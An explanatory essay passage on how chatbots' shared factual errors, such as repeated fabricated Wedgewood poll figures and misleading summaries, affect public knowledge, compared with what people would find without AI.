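Suppose 1,000 people each estimate economic growth with a typical error of one percentage point. If their errors are independent, the average of their estimates will typically be off by about 0.03 points (1/√1,000). If they all ask the same chatbot and get the same figure, one point too high, the average will be off by the full point. Markets, surveys and public debate depend to some extent on individual errors canceling out, so a shared error could matter more than the same number of separate ones.

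In October 2026, during the midterm campaign, Wedgewood Polls admitted that it had fabricated survey data. Innovating for the Public Good's *FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS* (2026) searched the answers from its voting test and found 869 that quoted a Wedgewood poll, covering 15 of the 63 races. All seven products repeated the fake figures, Copilot most often (298 times) and Gemini least often (13). Of 122 such answers about races in Georgia, 34 presented the poll as the latest survey, and none that the researchers reviewed questioned the pollster.

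This was a retrieval error. The chatbots mostly took the figures from sites that collect polls, several of which had accepted the data as genuine, and none cited Wedgewood's own website. The 869 answers were only about 0.6% of the total, and the researchers didn't measure whether any real voters saw them or changed their minds.

Chatbots often draw on the same sources. In a test of six chatbots on news questions, Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* found that English Wikipedia was the most cited source overall and among the top three in every region. An error on Wikipedia can therefore end up in many chatbots' answers, but one correction there could also fix many of them.

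Users don't all get the same answer, though. Hsu reports in *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* that researchers at MIT are studying how chatbots' election answers vary between users, but consider it too early to draw firm conclusions about accuracy or bias. Random variation in the output also produces different figures, so people are less likely to share an error but find it harder to agree on the number.

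One longer-term effect is still conjecture. People may publish a chatbot's wrong figure, developers may include it in new training text, and later models may repeat it more confidently. Each step is plausible, but the size of the effect would depend on how many pages give the wrong figure compared with the right one, and on how developers filter their data.

The other harm is that people stop visiting the sites that produce the data. A national statistical office can survive a drop in visits because taxes pay for it, although its budget might become harder to defend. A local newspaper or a commercial data provider depends much more directly on readers. If one closed, chatbots would lose a source of accurate information to retrieve and train on.

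AI Democracy Projects' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* (2024) suggests a broader harm, a "steady erosion of the truth" through hundreds of small mistakes that leave voters frustrated and ready to give up. Its testers found many mistakes in the models of early 2024, but they didn't measure frustration or turnout. In the UK experiment on political beliefs, people who used a chatbot ended up as well informed as those who searched the internet, which is evidence against the strongest version of this worry.

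### What would people have found otherwise?

The harm from a 14% error rate depends partly on what people would have done without the chatbot. They might have found the right page, found a wrong one, asked a friend or not looked at all.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people want to know a voting rule. Without a chatbot, 60 look it up and the other 40 don't bother. Of the 60, 57 get the right answer and 3 get a wrong one. With a chatbot, all 100 ask, and 86 get the right answer and 14 get a wrong one. The chatbot has given 29 more people the right answer and 11 more people a wrong one. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than none. A wrong figure for a county's population is hardly worse than no figure, but a wrong registration deadline could be much worse than none, because someone who is aware that they don't know the date may still check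 it in time.

In some experiments, chatbots have helped people answer questions. Ash, Galletta and Opocher tested BallotBot, a chatbot that answers questions about ballot measures, against a traditional voter guide. On questions that required reading further into the guide, BallotBot's users were 18% more accurate and took 10% less time. BallotBot made no difference to accuracy on basic questions. This is good evidence that a chatbot can help people find details they would otherwise miss, but BallotBot was built for this one job, and a general chatbot might do worse.

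People who ask a chatbot about their finances usually wouldn't see a professional otherwise. Only about 9% of British adults get regulated financial advice, according to 金融界. WNYC's *AI chatbots are offering financial advice. Should you trust them?* describes a study that simulated people's finances over a lifetime and found that following an AI's advice would generally have left them with more savings. There were exceptions, such as overly harsh spending cuts after a job loss. Because the study was a simulation, it also leaves out people who would have misunderstood the advice or given up on it.

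King's Business School's *AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk* compared nine models with 190 human advisers on the same ten fictional clients. Most of the models were too cautious, which could cost an investor up to £42,000 over 20 years for every £100,000 invested. But the human advisers' fees offset much of their advantage. The models' caution is an error of judgment, so better recall wouldn't fix it.

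None of these studies tested people who wanted a single statistic. The best alternative for them is often an official table, and using a chatbot can turn out better or worse than searching the table themselves. Google's wrong summary of British growth in 1973 would have made things worse for anyone who didn't read on to the official page below it. But someone choosing among Tebrake's many similar series might easily have picked a wrong figure even without a chatbot.
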